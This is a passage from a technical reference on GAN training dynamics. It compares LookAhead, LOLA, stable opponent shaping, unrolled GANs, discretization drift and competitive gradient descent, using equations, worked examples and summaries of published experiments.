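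To compare the methods, let $L_G$ and $L_D$ be the two players' losses, $\nabla_G$ and $\nabla_D$ the gradients with respect to their parameters, and $\nabla^2_{GD}$ the matrix of mixed second derivatives. The discriminator's predicted step is $\Delta\theta_D = -\eta\,\nabla_D L_D$. For small steps, the generator's gradient under each method is:

| Method | Generator's gradient |
|---|---|
| Naive learning | $\nabla_G L_G$ |
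| LookAhead | $\nabla_G L_G - \eta\,(\nabla^2_{GD} L_G)\,\nabla_D L_D$ |
| LOLA, as published in 2017 | $\nabla_G L_G - \eta\,(\nabla^2_{GD} L_D)\,\nabla_D L_G$ |
| Full LOLA | $\nabla_G L_G - \eta\,(\nabla^2_{GD} L_G)\,\nabla_D L_D - \eta\,(\nabla^2_{GD} L_D)\,\nabla_D L_G$ |

LookAhead's correction is the change in the generator's gradient caused by the discriminator's predicted step. LOLA's correction is the shaping term, which multiplies the generator's effect on the discriminator's step by the effect of the discriminator's parameters on the generator's loss.

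The 2017 version of LOLA therefore contains no anticipation. Foerster and colleagues dropped that cross term to focus on shaping, and left its effects to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored it and found that it was key to making LOLA stable.

Full LOLA is the small-step approximation of a GAN with one unrolling step. Unrolling can simulate many steps and differentiates through them exactly. Only the generator looks ahead in an unrolled GAN, whereas both players usually do in LOLA. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged the similarity and noted that unrolling requires an end-to-end differentiable loss. Such a loss is often unavailable in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, so they also derived a version of LOLA that estimates the gradients from sampled play.

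### Why shaping doubles the correction in a zero-sum game

In the zero-sum GAN, $L_G = V$ and $L_D = -V$. Substituting these into the table makes the two corrections identical:

$$-\eta\,(\nabla^2_{GD} V)(-\nabla_D V) \;=\; -\eta\,(-\nabla^2_{GD} V)\,\nabla_D V \;=\; \eta\,(\nabla^2_{GD} V)\,\nabla_D V$$

To first order, a generator that only predicts the discriminator's step makes the same update as one that only shapes that step. Full LOLA does both, so it applies the same correction twice.

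In the bilinear game from earlier, this gives the following average changes in the squared distance from the equilibrium (calculated for this reference). Both players use the same method and update simultaneously at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Method used by both players | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Naive learning | +1.00% |
| LookAhead | −0.99% |
| LOLA, as published in 2017 | −0.99% |
| Full LOLA | −2.96% |

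Doubling the correction triples the speed of convergence because half of LookAhead's correction offsets the outward drift of simultaneous steps. So a large difference in speed between LookAhead and full LOLA is not evidence that steering does something new.

A method that involves no prediction can produce the same update. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2018) introduced symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), which corrects for the tendency of players' gradients to rotate around an equilibrium. Letcher (2018) proved in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* that full LOLA and SGA are identical in two-player zero-sum games if their correction strengths match.

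In the original LOLA experiments, Foerster and colleagues tested the method on repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. After training with exact gradients, the probability of equilibrium play was 98.8% for LOLA and zero for naive learning. But LookAhead would make the same updates in this game, so the result doesn't show that shaping is better than anticipation.

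### Where the two corrections differ

With general losses, the anticipation correction uses the mixed derivatives of $L_G$ and the gradient of $L_D$, while the shaping term uses the mixed derivatives of $L_D$ and the gradient of $L_G$. The two terms are equal if one loss is a multiple of the other, so they can differ only when the players' interests are neither exactly opposed nor exactly shared. They are therefore equal in both zero-sum and common-payoff games, and Letcher proved the same doubling for common-payoff games.

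Even a small change to a zero-sum game can be enough. Letcher started with the bilinear game and gave each player an extra term that only the other player controls:

$$L_1 = xy - y, \qquad L_2 = -xy + x$$

Player 1 sets $x$ and player 2 sets $y$. The extra terms don't affect naive learning or LookAhead, because neither player can change its own extra term directly. LookAhead still settles at $x = y = 0$, where both losses are zero. Full LOLA takes the extra terms into account, since each player can influence the other's next step. At a learning rate of 0.1, it settles where the losses are −0.12 and −0.07, so both players gain (calculated for this reference). Mutual shaping can also leave the players worse off, as it does in the "tandem game" that Letcher and colleagues constructed.

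Many GANs contain such a term. The $R_1$ penalty, for example, depends only on the discriminator's parameters and normally appears only in the discriminator's loss. It changes the discriminator step that the generator should anticipate, but not how the generator's samples affect that step.

### What the non-saturating loss changes

Prediction and steering are easiest to separate when the discriminator is already optimal. Its next step is then zero, so the generator has no movement to predict, and any correction that unrolling still adds to the generator's gradient must come from steering.

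With the zero-sum loss, the shaping term is also zero, by Danskin's theorem. The non-saturating loss depends only on the scores of generated samples and falls as they rise, whereas the discriminator's optimum balances those scores against the scores of real examples. Even at that optimum, a small change in the discriminator could therefore lower the generator's loss, and the generator can cause such a change by changing its samples.

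The example with two kinds of image shows how large this effect is. Half of the real images are A, the generator makes 40% A, and the discriminator is optimal for that mix. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the gradient with respect to the share of A, where a negative value pushes the generator towards making more A. The shaping term is calculated for a discriminator that retrains fully after any change.

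| Generator's loss | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of $V$ | −0.205 | 0 | −0.205 |
| Only the part of $V$ for generated samples | −0.205 | +0.101 | −0.104 |
| Non-saturating loss | −0.201 | −0.101 | −0.302 |

The second row leaves the real-data part of $V$ out of the generator's loss, which is an easy mistake to make when unrolling a GAN. Ordinary training can omit this part because it doesn't contain $\theta_G$. Unrolling makes the discriminator's future parameters depend on $\theta_G$, so the real-data part affects the generator's gradient. Omitting it turns a zero-sum game into a general-sum one and, in this example, halves the gradient.

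In all three cases the generator's loss after full retraining is lowest at 50% A, so the shaping term changes how strongly the generator moves but not where it ends up. Shorter unrolling can shift the end point. Suppose 70% of the real images are A. With the non-saturating loss and one simulated step on the discriminator's raw scores, at a learning rate of 0.1, the generator would settle at about 69.6% A rather than matching the data (calculated for this reference). Making slightly less A leads the discriminator to raise A's score, which lowers the generator's predicted loss because most of its samples are still A. The generator therefore gains by moving away from the data, which pure anticipation would not make it do.

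### The same algorithms on two games

Letcher and colleagues compared these methods on a GAN and on a game that rewards cooperation. They also introduced stable opponent shaping (SOS), which adds a fraction $p$ of the shaping term to LookAhead's gradient, so $p = 0$ gives LookAhead and $p = 1$ gives LOLA.

At every step, SOS reduces $p$ if the shaping term would otherwise turn the update too far against LookAhead's direction. It also makes $p$ very small when the players' ordinary gradients are small, so shaping fades out near an equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. Full LOLA has no such guarantee in general, because its shaping term can push the players away from an equilibrium.

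The GAN experiment reused a set-up from *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2018). The data formed 16 Gaussian clusters in a four-by-four grid, and both networks had six layers of 384 units. With naive learning, the generator collapsed onto a few clusters and then hopped between them. With full LOLA and SOS, it spread its samples over all 16 within 8,000 iterations. With LookAhead, it collapsed and hopped at first, began to add clusters near iteration 8,000, and covered them all in a longer run.

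The other game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game repeats, players can respond to each other's earlier choices. For example, a well-known strategy called tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

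Each player had five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. LOLA and SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, with average losses close to 1. LookAhead and naive learning mostly led to defection. The table also includes SGA and consensus optimization, which penalizes the size of both players' gradients.

| Method | 16-cluster GAN | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
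|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | Collapsed and hopped | Mostly defected |
| LookAhead | Covered all clusters, very slowly | Mostly defected |
| Consensus optimization | Covered all clusters | Mostly defected |
| SGA | Covered all clusters | Mostly defected |
| Full LOLA | Covered all clusters, but often drifted away later | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| SOS | Covered all clusters and stayed stable | Mostly tit-for-tat |

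The prisoner's dilemma reveals differences between methods that the GAN doesn't. SGA and consensus optimization failed to produce cooperation there, yet both stabilized the GAN, even though neither is designed to shape the other learner. Stabilizing the GAN is therefore poor evidence that a method steers the other learner.

### Why prediction alone leads to defection

In this game, cooperating raises a player's own loss by 1 and lowers the other player's loss by 2, whatever the other does. Suppose player 1 responds only to player 2's last move and is more likely to cooperate after player 2 has cooperated than after player 2 has defected. Call the difference between these probabilities $r$. Cooperating once more then raises player 2's loss by 1 now and lowers its expected loss in the next round by $2r$. Letcher and colleagues weighted each round at 0.96 of the one before, so cooperating lowers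 player 2's weighted total loss when $2 \times 0.96 \times r > 1$, or $r > 0.52$ (calculated for this reference).

Player 1 can therefore make player 2 learn to cooperate by reciprocating strongly enough. But each time player 1 cooperates after player 2 cooperates, it gives up some payoff, and it gains nothing in return against a fixed player who doesn't reciprocate. LookAhead holds player 2's predicted step fixed, so its gradient includes the lost payoff but not the benefit of changing what player 2 learns. LOLA's shaping term includes that benefit.

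The original 2017 version of LOLA had a shaping term but no anticipation. Foerster and colleagues found an 81.0% probability of tit-for-tat and an average loss of 1.06 with LOLA, compared with 20.8% and 1.98 with naive learning. In this game, shaping alone was enough to produce cooperation, but anticipation alone was not.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also pairs a LOLA player with a naive learner, which is closer to an unrolled GAN because only one side looks ahead. The LOLA player lost 1.28 per round and the naive learner lost 1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who lost 1.99 each, though the LOLA player gained more. In a zero-sum GAN, the two sides can't both gain, because any gain for the generator is a loss for the discriminator.

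### Which loss did the GAN experiment use?

Neither Letcher and colleagues nor *Differentiable Game Mechanics* specifies the generator's loss in describing the 16-cluster experiment. Both describe GANs as two-player zero-sum games, which makes the zero-sum loss more likely, but many researchers also describe GANs trained with the non-saturating loss that way.

The results fit a zero-sum game fairly well. In such a game, LookAhead and full LOLA would apply the same correction at different strengths, which is consistent with their eventually covering the same clusters at different speeds. SGA also matched full LOLA, and in a zero-sum game the two methods would be identical at equal correction strengths.

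LOLA's later drift is harder to explain. Letcher and colleagues suggested that LOLA drifts because it keeps trying to exploit the other network's learning, whereas SOS stops doing so near an equilibrium. But in a zero-sum game, the shaping term is zero at an equilibrium, and Letcher proved that LOLA converges to stable equilibria from nearby. A non-saturating loss would explain the drift, since its shaping term can move the generator off the data. Learning rates that were too high or noise from small batches would also explain it. The theorem also assumes an isolated equilibrium, which large networks rarely have because many parameter settings compute the same function.

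### Are unrolled GANs an early case of opponent shaping?

Mathematically, unrolled GANs can be called an opponent-shaping method because the generator's gradient contains a shaping term, which is what distinguishes LOLA from LookAhead. Metz and colleagues published unrolled GANs a year before LOLA. Foerster and colleagues claimed only that LOLA was the first method to aim to shape other agents' learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

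But Metz and colleagues wanted the generator to minimize its loss against the best possible discriminator, and unrolling was an approximation they could compute. They weren't trying to change what the real discriminator would learn. With the zero-sum loss, the shaping term disappears as the approximation becomes exact. Until then, the term has much the same effect as simulating more steps, as in the quadratic example.

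The choice of $K$ also fits this reading. The real discriminator takes one step before the generator moves again, so a generator trained to steer that step should simulate one update. Ten simulated updates model a discriminator that trains much longer against a fixed generator, yet the generator covered far more of Stacked MNIST with ten than with one. This isn't decisive, because the generator changes slowly, and ten simulated updates may roughly predict its influence on the discriminator over the next ten rounds.

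Letcher and colleagues raise a related objection to LOLA. It assumes that a player's update affects the opponent's current step, but when both players update simultaneously, the opponent can't respond to the new parameters until the next step. This objection doesn't apply to a GAN with alternating updates in which the generator moves first, because the discriminator then trains on samples from the updated generator, as the shaping term assumes.

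Definitions of opponent shaping don't settle the question either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* calls LookAhead "a precursor" to opponent shaping, which implies that prediction alone doesn't qualify. By that standard, an unrolled GAN qualifies only if it keeps its full gradient, because a stop-gradient removes the shaping term. More recent work relies less on differentiating through an opponent's update. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a newer method, Advantage Alignment, that reduces shaping to a simple first-order update. If methods without LOLA's second derivatives count as shaping, then shaping is defined by its effect on the other learner rather than by a particular term.

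A more useful test is whether better prediction could replace the shaping term. It can't in the prisoner's dilemma, at least for players who start out likely to defect, because predicting defection more accurately only makes defection look like the right response. In a zero-sum GAN, better prediction can largely replace the shaping term. Consistent with this, in the stop-gradient experiment by Metz and colleagues, which used the zero-sum loss, doubling the number of steps made up for removing the shaping term when the discriminator lagged behind. An unrolled GAN with the zero-sum loss therefore has the form of opponent shaping, but it helps mostly by approximating a well-trained discriminator faster.

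The case for steering is stronger with the non-saturating loss, because part of the shaping term can remain however well the discriminator is trained. Metz and colleagues used this loss in some of their experiments, but not in their stop-gradient comparison. Repeating that comparison with the non-saturating loss and increasing numbers of unrolling steps would distinguish prediction from steering. If the version without shaping came to perform as well as the full version, the generator would have gained only from prediction. If a gap remained once the simulated discriminator had converged, it would have to come from steering.

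## Do ordinary updates already affect how the other network learns?

In ordinary training, the generator's gradient has no term for the discriminator's response. But because training takes finite steps, the generator can still move as if its loss contained such a term. In some setups, this implicit term has the opposite sign to the one that unrolling adds.

### Finite steps act like a changed loss

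Discretization drift is the gap between where a gradient step lands and the path continuous training would follow. Backward error analysis describes this drift by finding a slightly different continuous path that passes much closer to where the step lands. For a single network with loss $L$ and learning rate $\eta$, continuous training on $L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$ follows this new path. Finite steps therefore behave as if the loss included a small penalty on large gradients.

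Rosca and colleagues extended this analysis to two players. For a zero-sum GAN with equal learning rates and simultaneous updates, the modified losses are

$$\tilde L_D = -V + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_D}V\|^2 - \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_G}V\|^2$$

$$\tilde L_G = V + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_G}V\|^2 - \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_D}V\|^2$$

When both networks update simultaneously, each behaves as if it were reducing the norm of its own gradient and increasing the norm of the other's. This pushes the generator towards samples from which the discriminator can learn more. One-step unrolling has the opposite effect on the generator, because it adds $+\eta\|\nabla_{\theta_D}V\|^2$ to the generator's loss, which penalizes large discriminator gradients.

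If the discriminator updates first and the generator then responds to the new discriminator, the last term of the generator's loss changes sign:

$$\tilde L_G = V + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_G}V\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_D}V\|^2$$

The discriminator's modified loss stays the same.

The sign of the hidden term depends on whether the generator uses the discriminator from before or after its update. In continuous training, the discriminator changes while the generator moves, so on average it is half a step past its starting point. Compared with that average, the discriminator used in a simultaneous update is half a step behind, and the one used in an alternating update is half a step ahead. To first order, looking one full step ahead adds $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla_{\theta_D}V\|^2$ to the generator's effective loss, so half a step either way gives the $\pm\frac{\eta}{4}$ above (calculated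 for this reference). The hidden term therefore comes from using an older or newer discriminator, not from differentiating through the discriminator's update.

In the bilinear game $V = -\psi\theta$, the modified losses for simultaneous updates give

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi + \frac{\eta}{2}\theta, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta + \frac{\eta}{2}\psi$$

Both extra terms push outwards, which matches the outward spiral of simultaneous updates. With alternating updates, the generator's extra term becomes $-\frac{\eta}{2}\theta$, which pulls inwards and cancels the discriminator's outward push over a full cycle. The modified equations then keep $\theta^2 + \psi^2 - \eta\theta\psi$ constant, exactly as the real alternating updates do.

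The table puts these results beside one-step unrolling (all calculated for this reference, with $\eta = 0.1$ in the last column).

| Updates | Generator's effective weight on $\lVert\nabla_{\theta_D}V\rVert^2$ | Change in squared distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $-\eta/4$ | +1% |
| Alternating, discriminator first | $+\eta/4$ | 0% on average |
| Simultaneous, with one unrolling step | $+3\eta/4$ | −1% |

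When the learning rates differ, the conclusion depends on how the analysis measures time. The 2021 paper used a separate time scale for each network and concluded that the sign changes under alternating updates only if the discriminator's learning rate is more than half the generator's. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) used one time scale for both networks and found that alternating updates always push the generator to reduce the discriminator's gradient. The bilinear game supports the 2023 analysis. When the generator has the higher learning rate, the 2021 equations predict an outward spiral, but small alternating steps stay bounded, as the 2023 equations predict (calculated for this reference).

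### What the drift does to image GANs

Rosca and colleagues trained GANs with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, using the zero-sum loss and plain gradient steps without momentum. Alternating updates did much better than simultaneous ones. At equal learning rates, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a numerical method that follows the continuous path more closely, also improved training.

They then cancelled the drift directly. Under simultaneous updates, they added $\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla_{\theta_D}V\|^2$ to the generator's loss and the corresponding term to the discriminator's, with $\eta$ set to each network's own learning rate. The generator's added term is Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty with a very small coefficient. The best runs matched the peak Inception Score of GANs trained with Adam, about 7.5, but needed more iterations.

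Those results come from the top 10% of models in a search over learning rates and random seeds, and typical runs were much less reliable. With the best learning rates and 50 seeds, the average score was 5.61 with a standard deviation of 2.34. More than half of the runs scored above 7, but others barely learned. Limiting the size of each gradient entry raised roughly another 10% of the runs above 7, so Rosca and colleagues suspected that large gradients, perhaps early in training, caused the failures.

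Under alternating updates, cancelling both networks' interaction terms could make training worse, while cancelling only the discriminator's term made results less variable. This suggests that the generator's interaction term, which implicitly pushes the generator to reduce the discriminator's gradient, is useful.

Another experiment varied the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's from 0.1 to 5. Alternating training worked best at ratios of about 0.5 and above, while simultaneous training showed no such pattern. Under the single-clock analysis, the sign is the same at every ratio, so it cannot explain this pattern, which had seemed to confirm the 2021 rule about the sign. Perhaps a faster discriminator keeps up better with the generator. Rosca's thesis also compared the two versions' corrections on GANs and found no significant difference in results.

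With the non-saturating loss, the order of the updates made little difference. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) offered a reason in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*. In a general-sum game, the interaction term changes from the squared size of one gradient to a dot product of two gradients, one from each player's loss, with the second taken at the previous parameters.

In the discriminator's modified loss, this term gives the most weight to current samples that fool the discriminator. With the zero-sum loss, those samples also dominate the generator's next update, so the drift has a strong effect. With the non-saturating loss, the generator's update depends mostly on samples that the discriminator rejects, which the term gives little weight. Rosca and Deisenroth left experimental tests of their analysis to future work. If the analysis is right, discretization drift matters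 less for most GANs in use than for the zero-sum GANs in the 2021 experiments.

### Stability that exists only in joint training

*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2020) describes a different effect of training two networks together. With implicit competitive regularization, joint training can settle at points that would be unstable if one network trained while the other stayed fixed.

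Schäfer and colleagues were trying to explain why GANs produce realistic images. An unrestricted discriminator can pick out every image in a finite training set and reject everything else, so its best achievable loss doesn't measure the generator's quality. Gradient penalties prevent this by limiting how fast scores change with distance between images, but they measure distance pixel by pixel. Slightly warping a photograph of foliage moves it a long way in pixel distance, even though a person can't see the change. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that the explanation must lie in the training process rather than in the loss. R3GAN later produced very good images with two pixel-based penalties, but this doesn't settle why the images are good.

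Their basic example is a zero-sum game with one number per player:

$$\min_x \max_y \; x^2 + 10xy + y^2$$

Here $x$ represents the generator and $y$ the discriminator. If $x$ stays fixed, gradient ascent on $y$ diverges to infinity from almost any starting point. When $x = 0$, the worst choice for $y$ is $0$, so $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous training still converges to $(0,0)$ with learning rates of 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$.

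Suppose $y$ moves slightly above zero. The $10xy$ term then pushes $x$ below zero, and once $x$ is far enough down, the same term pushes $y$ back. The pair rotates around $(0,0)$. The $x^2$ term damps the rotation and the $y^2$ term feeds it, so the outcome depends on which player moves faster. One simultaneous step is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 2\eta_x & -10\eta_x \\ 10\eta_y & 1 + 2\eta_y \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

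The eigenvalues are complex at all three settings below, and the determinant is the average factor by which the squared distance from $(0,0)$ changes per step (calculated for this reference).

| Learning rate of $x$ | Learning rate of $y$ | Determinant | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.926 | −7.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.086 | +8.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.246 | +24.6% |

Swapping the learning rates turns convergence into rapid divergence, as Schäfer and colleagues also found in simulation.

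In this game, discretization drift weakens the stability rather than causing it. With infinitely small steps and the same 9-to-1 ratio of speeds, the squared distance would fall by 14.8% over the time of one step, twice as fast as with the finite steps (calculated for this reference).

### Does joint training favour good generators?

To connect the example to images, Schäfer and colleagues hypothesized that a discriminator learns to detect a flaw faster when the flaw is more visually obvious. Their thesis is that joint training selectively stabilizes generators against which the discriminator can improve only slowly. If both are true, joint training favours generators whose flaws are hard to see.

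To test the hypothesis, they stopped training a CIFAR-10 GAN at several stages to obtain generators of different quality. They froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Each discriminator started from a network that could already classify the ten kinds of image, so that the time needed to learn basic visual features wouldn't distort the comparison. All the discriminators eventually became almost perfect, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception Scores. This fits the hypothesis, although the Inception Score is computed with a neural network, so it is an imperfect measure of what people notice. The test also provides no evidence for or against the thesis, since no generator was training.

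Schäfer and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST for 9,000 iterations, until it drew good digits, and saved both networks as a checkpoint. When they froze the generator and continued training the discriminator, the discriminator's loss fell almost to zero. When they continued training both networks, the loss stayed roughly stable, and the discriminator's scores on 1,000 reference images moved away from their checkpoint values much more slowly than with the generator frozen.

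They then trained the checkpoint generator for a few iterations against the over-trained discriminator, whose loss rose rapidly. When they trained the same generator against the checkpoint discriminator instead, the loss rose only slowly. They interpreted this as a threat of counterattack, meaning that a discriminator that moves too far from the checkpoint becomes easy to fool. Neither network has to plan the counterattack, because it results from ordinary gradient steps.

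The MNIST test shows that a moving generator restrains the discriminator. But any moving generator makes the discriminator's task harder than a frozen one does, whatever its images look like. The thesis also requires the restraint to be stronger around good generators, which the experiment couldn't show because it used only one checkpoint. Repeating it from checkpoints of different quality would test the thesis more directly.

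The closest evidence for selection comes from a toy problem in which the generator had to match a target with two coordinates but could not match both at once. It alternated between them when the discriminator could detect errors in both equally well. Schäfer and colleagues then shrank one coordinate a hundredfold before the discriminator saw it, which made errors in the other much easier to learn. As the thesis predicts, the generator then kept the easily checked coordinate accurate for long periods in 13 of 20 runs, though even in those runs the stability was temporary.

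### Competitive gradient descent

Schäfer and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger if each network anticipated the other's move. They used a method from Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*. At each step, the two players solve a small approximate game and make the moves that form its Nash equilibrium. Write $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_D$ for their moves and $M$ for the matrix of mixed second derivatives of $V$. The approximate game is

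$$\min_{\Delta_G}\; \Delta_G^\top \nabla_G V + \Delta_G^\top M \Delta_D + \frac{\|\Delta_G\|^2}{2\eta}$$

$$\max_{\Delta_D}\; \Delta_D^\top \nabla_D V + \Delta_G^\top M \Delta_D - \frac{\|\Delta_D\|^2}{2\eta}$$

The squared terms discourage large moves, and without the terms containing $M$ the solution would be ordinary simultaneous gradient steps. With them, the generator's move is

$$\Delta_G = -\eta\,(I + \eta^2 M M^\top)^{-1}\,(\nabla_G V + \eta M \nabla_D V)$$

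The last bracket is LookAhead's gradient. The inverse matrix accounts for the discriminator also anticipating the generator, the generator anticipating that, and so on without end.

Schäfer and Anandkumar noted that the correction in the bracket can be read either as anticipating the other player or as reducing the other player's gradient. They also said that removing the inverse matrix from their method gives first-order LOLA. That is true in zero-sum games, but in general-sum games their formula contains LookAhead's correction and not LOLA's shaping term. At a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's move as given, so neither chooses its move to change the other's.

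In the bilinear game, competitive gradient descent converges at any learning rate because each step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 + \eta^2$. It still converges when the interaction is stronger. With $\eta = 0.2$ and an interaction six times as strong, the squared distance falls by 59% per step, whereas it grows by 63% if both players use LookAhead (calculated for this reference). In Schäfer and Anandkumar's experiment at this setting, every method except competitive gradient descent diverged.

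Kishan (2020), in *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"*, repeated the small experiments and largely confirmed their results. In a GAN with two Gaussian clusters, competitive gradient descent learned both clusters at all four learning rates tested, while three rival methods cycled and then diverged. Kishan found one failure in the bilinear game, for starting points on a particular line, although the exact formula predicts convergence from there too. On that line one player's first move is zero (calculated for this reference), so the numerical solver may have failed on a zero input.

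For CIFAR-10, Schäfer and colleagues added learning rates that adapt to each parameter to their method. They used it to train an existing GAN designed for WGAN-GP, with the gradient penalty removed. This gave the highest Inception Score in their comparison, around 10% above WGAN-GP trained with Adam, and a better FID. With the original GAN loss and little or no discriminator regularization, their method trained erratically but still scored higher than Adam.

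The method's main computational burden is solving for the inverse matrix. Software can do this without building the matrix, but each update then needs an inner loop. Kishan counts four passes through the model plus two for every inner iteration, compared with two to six in total for the rival methods. On CIFAR-10, the method was significantly slower, measured by total computation, than a WGAN that limited the discriminator's slope and used Adam.

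Schäfer and colleagues took the better scores as further evidence that implicit competitive regularization explains why GANs work. But competitive gradient descent also damps cycling, which could improve images even if joint training did not favor good generators. Rosca and colleagues concluded that the implicit effects of gradient steps both help and harm GAN training.

### An effect, a dynamic and an objective

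A generator can influence how the discriminator learns without tending to steer that learning in a useful direction. It can also have this tendency even if its loss doesn't reward such steering. The table separates these cases by their causes and by what would remove them.

| | Cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect on the other's learning | The generator's samples enter the discriminator's training batches | Training the discriminator on samples from another source |
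| A training dynamic that favours certain effects | The size, order or relative speed of the two networks' updates | Changing the step size, the order or the ratio of learning rates |
| An objective that rewards certain effects | The generator's loss includes the discriminator's response, and its gradient includes the shaping term | A stop-gradient |

In every GAN, each network's updates affect how the other learns. In a zero-sum GAN, the dynamics of alternating updates also favour samples from which the discriminator learns little, while those of simultaneous updates favour samples from which it learns more. Implicit competitive regularization, if the thesis is right, is another such dynamic. Only methods such as full unrolling and Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty put a reward for influencing the discriminator's learning in the generator's objective.

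A generator could slow the discriminator's learning through any of these mechanisms, and changing the learning rates can help tell them apart. Halving both rates halves the weight of discretization drift but leaves implicit competitive regularization largely in place, because that depends on the ratio between the rates. The strength of Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty, $\beta$, stays the same at any learning rate.

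## What must the generator know about the discriminator's update rule?

Discretization drift comes from ordinary gradient steps, so it requires no information about how the other network learns. Unrolling requires a lot. To simulate the discriminator's next updates, the generator's training code needs:

- the discriminator's current parameters, where the simulation starts
- its loss, including any penalty such as $R_1$
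- its optimizer and the optimizer's stored state
- its learning rate and any schedule for changing it
- the real examples and noise in its coming batches

The optimizer's state matters because Adam's next step depends partly on past gradients. With a momentum setting of 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in that step's direction, so a simulation that used plain gradient steps would exaggerate the immediate effect of new samples.

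One program usually trains both networks in a GAN, so the generator's update can use all of this information. It doesn't need the exact batches the discriminator will see next, since Metz and colleagues found no significant difference between reusing one batch for the unrolled steps and drawing fresh ones. Using the wrong learning rate can do more harm than using the wrong batches.

### A wrong learning rate

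Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call the learning rate that a player assumes for its opponent the look-ahead rate, and note that it may differ from the real one. Suppose that in the bilinear game the generator simulates one discriminator step at look-ahead rate $a$. Its own learning rate is $\eta_G$, and the discriminator's real rate is $\eta_D$. The generator's full gradient is $-\psi + 2a\theta$, so one simultaneous update is

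$$\begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ \psi \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 2a\eta_G & \eta_G \\ -\eta_D & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ \psi \end{pmatrix}$$

While the pair rotates, its squared distance from the equilibrium changes by an average of $\eta_G(\eta_D - 2a)$ per step, which follows from the determinant. The real discriminator rate, $\eta_D$, affects only the outward drift, $\eta_G\eta_D$, and the look-ahead rate, $a$, affects only the damping, $2a\eta_G$. Training therefore converges only if the look-ahead rate is more than half the real rate. Removing the shaping term halves the damping, so the look-ahead rate must then exceed the real rate.

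The table shows the change per step when the generator's own rate and its look-ahead rate are both 0.1. All the results in this example are calculated for this reference.

| Discriminator's real rate | No unrolling | Anticipation term only | Both terms | Both terms, alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.5% | −0.5% | −1.5% | −2% |
| 0.1 | +1% | 0% | −1% | −2% |
| 0.2 | +2% | +1% | 0% | −2% |
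| 0.4 | +4% | +3% | +2% | −2% |

Alternating updates have no outward drift to overcome, so even a badly underestimated rate damps the cycle.

Overestimating the rate is safer in this game. When both players update simultaneously with real rates of 0.1, raising the look-ahead rate speeds up convergence until the look-ahead rate reaches 1, ten times the true value. Training diverges only above about 10. Curvature in the discriminator's loss reduces this tolerance. In the earlier example with friction, at $c = 1$, the simulated discriminator overshoots its best value if the look-ahead rate is above 1 and diverges if it is above 2.

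### Learning about the other player from its behaviour

Foerster and colleagues also considered opponents whose parameters are hidden. Their LOLA player fitted a model to the opponent's recent actions, choosing the parameters that made those actions most likely, and then differentiated through a simulated update of the model. This estimates only the opponent's parameters, so the player still has to know the opponent's rewards and assume that the opponent learns by naive gradient steps at a given rate.

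Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA players had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from each other's actions. The researchers attributed the drop to errors in the estimates, which made the gradients noisier and more biased. Many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so observing actions can't reveal the true weights.

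In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues showed that a network's weights matter even if the model predicts the opponent's behaviour perfectly. They took two networks that had the same architecture and played the same policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but had different weights. After a single LOLA update, the policies were very different.

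How a gradient step changes a network's behaviour depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose the discriminator in the bilinear game has slope $\psi = 2w$ and trains $w$. A step on $w$ at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the slope as far as a step on $\psi$ at 0.4. A generator that knew the slope exactly but assumed the discriminator trained it directly would underestimate the effective learning rate fourfold. Simultaneous training would then diverge, as the last row of the table shows.

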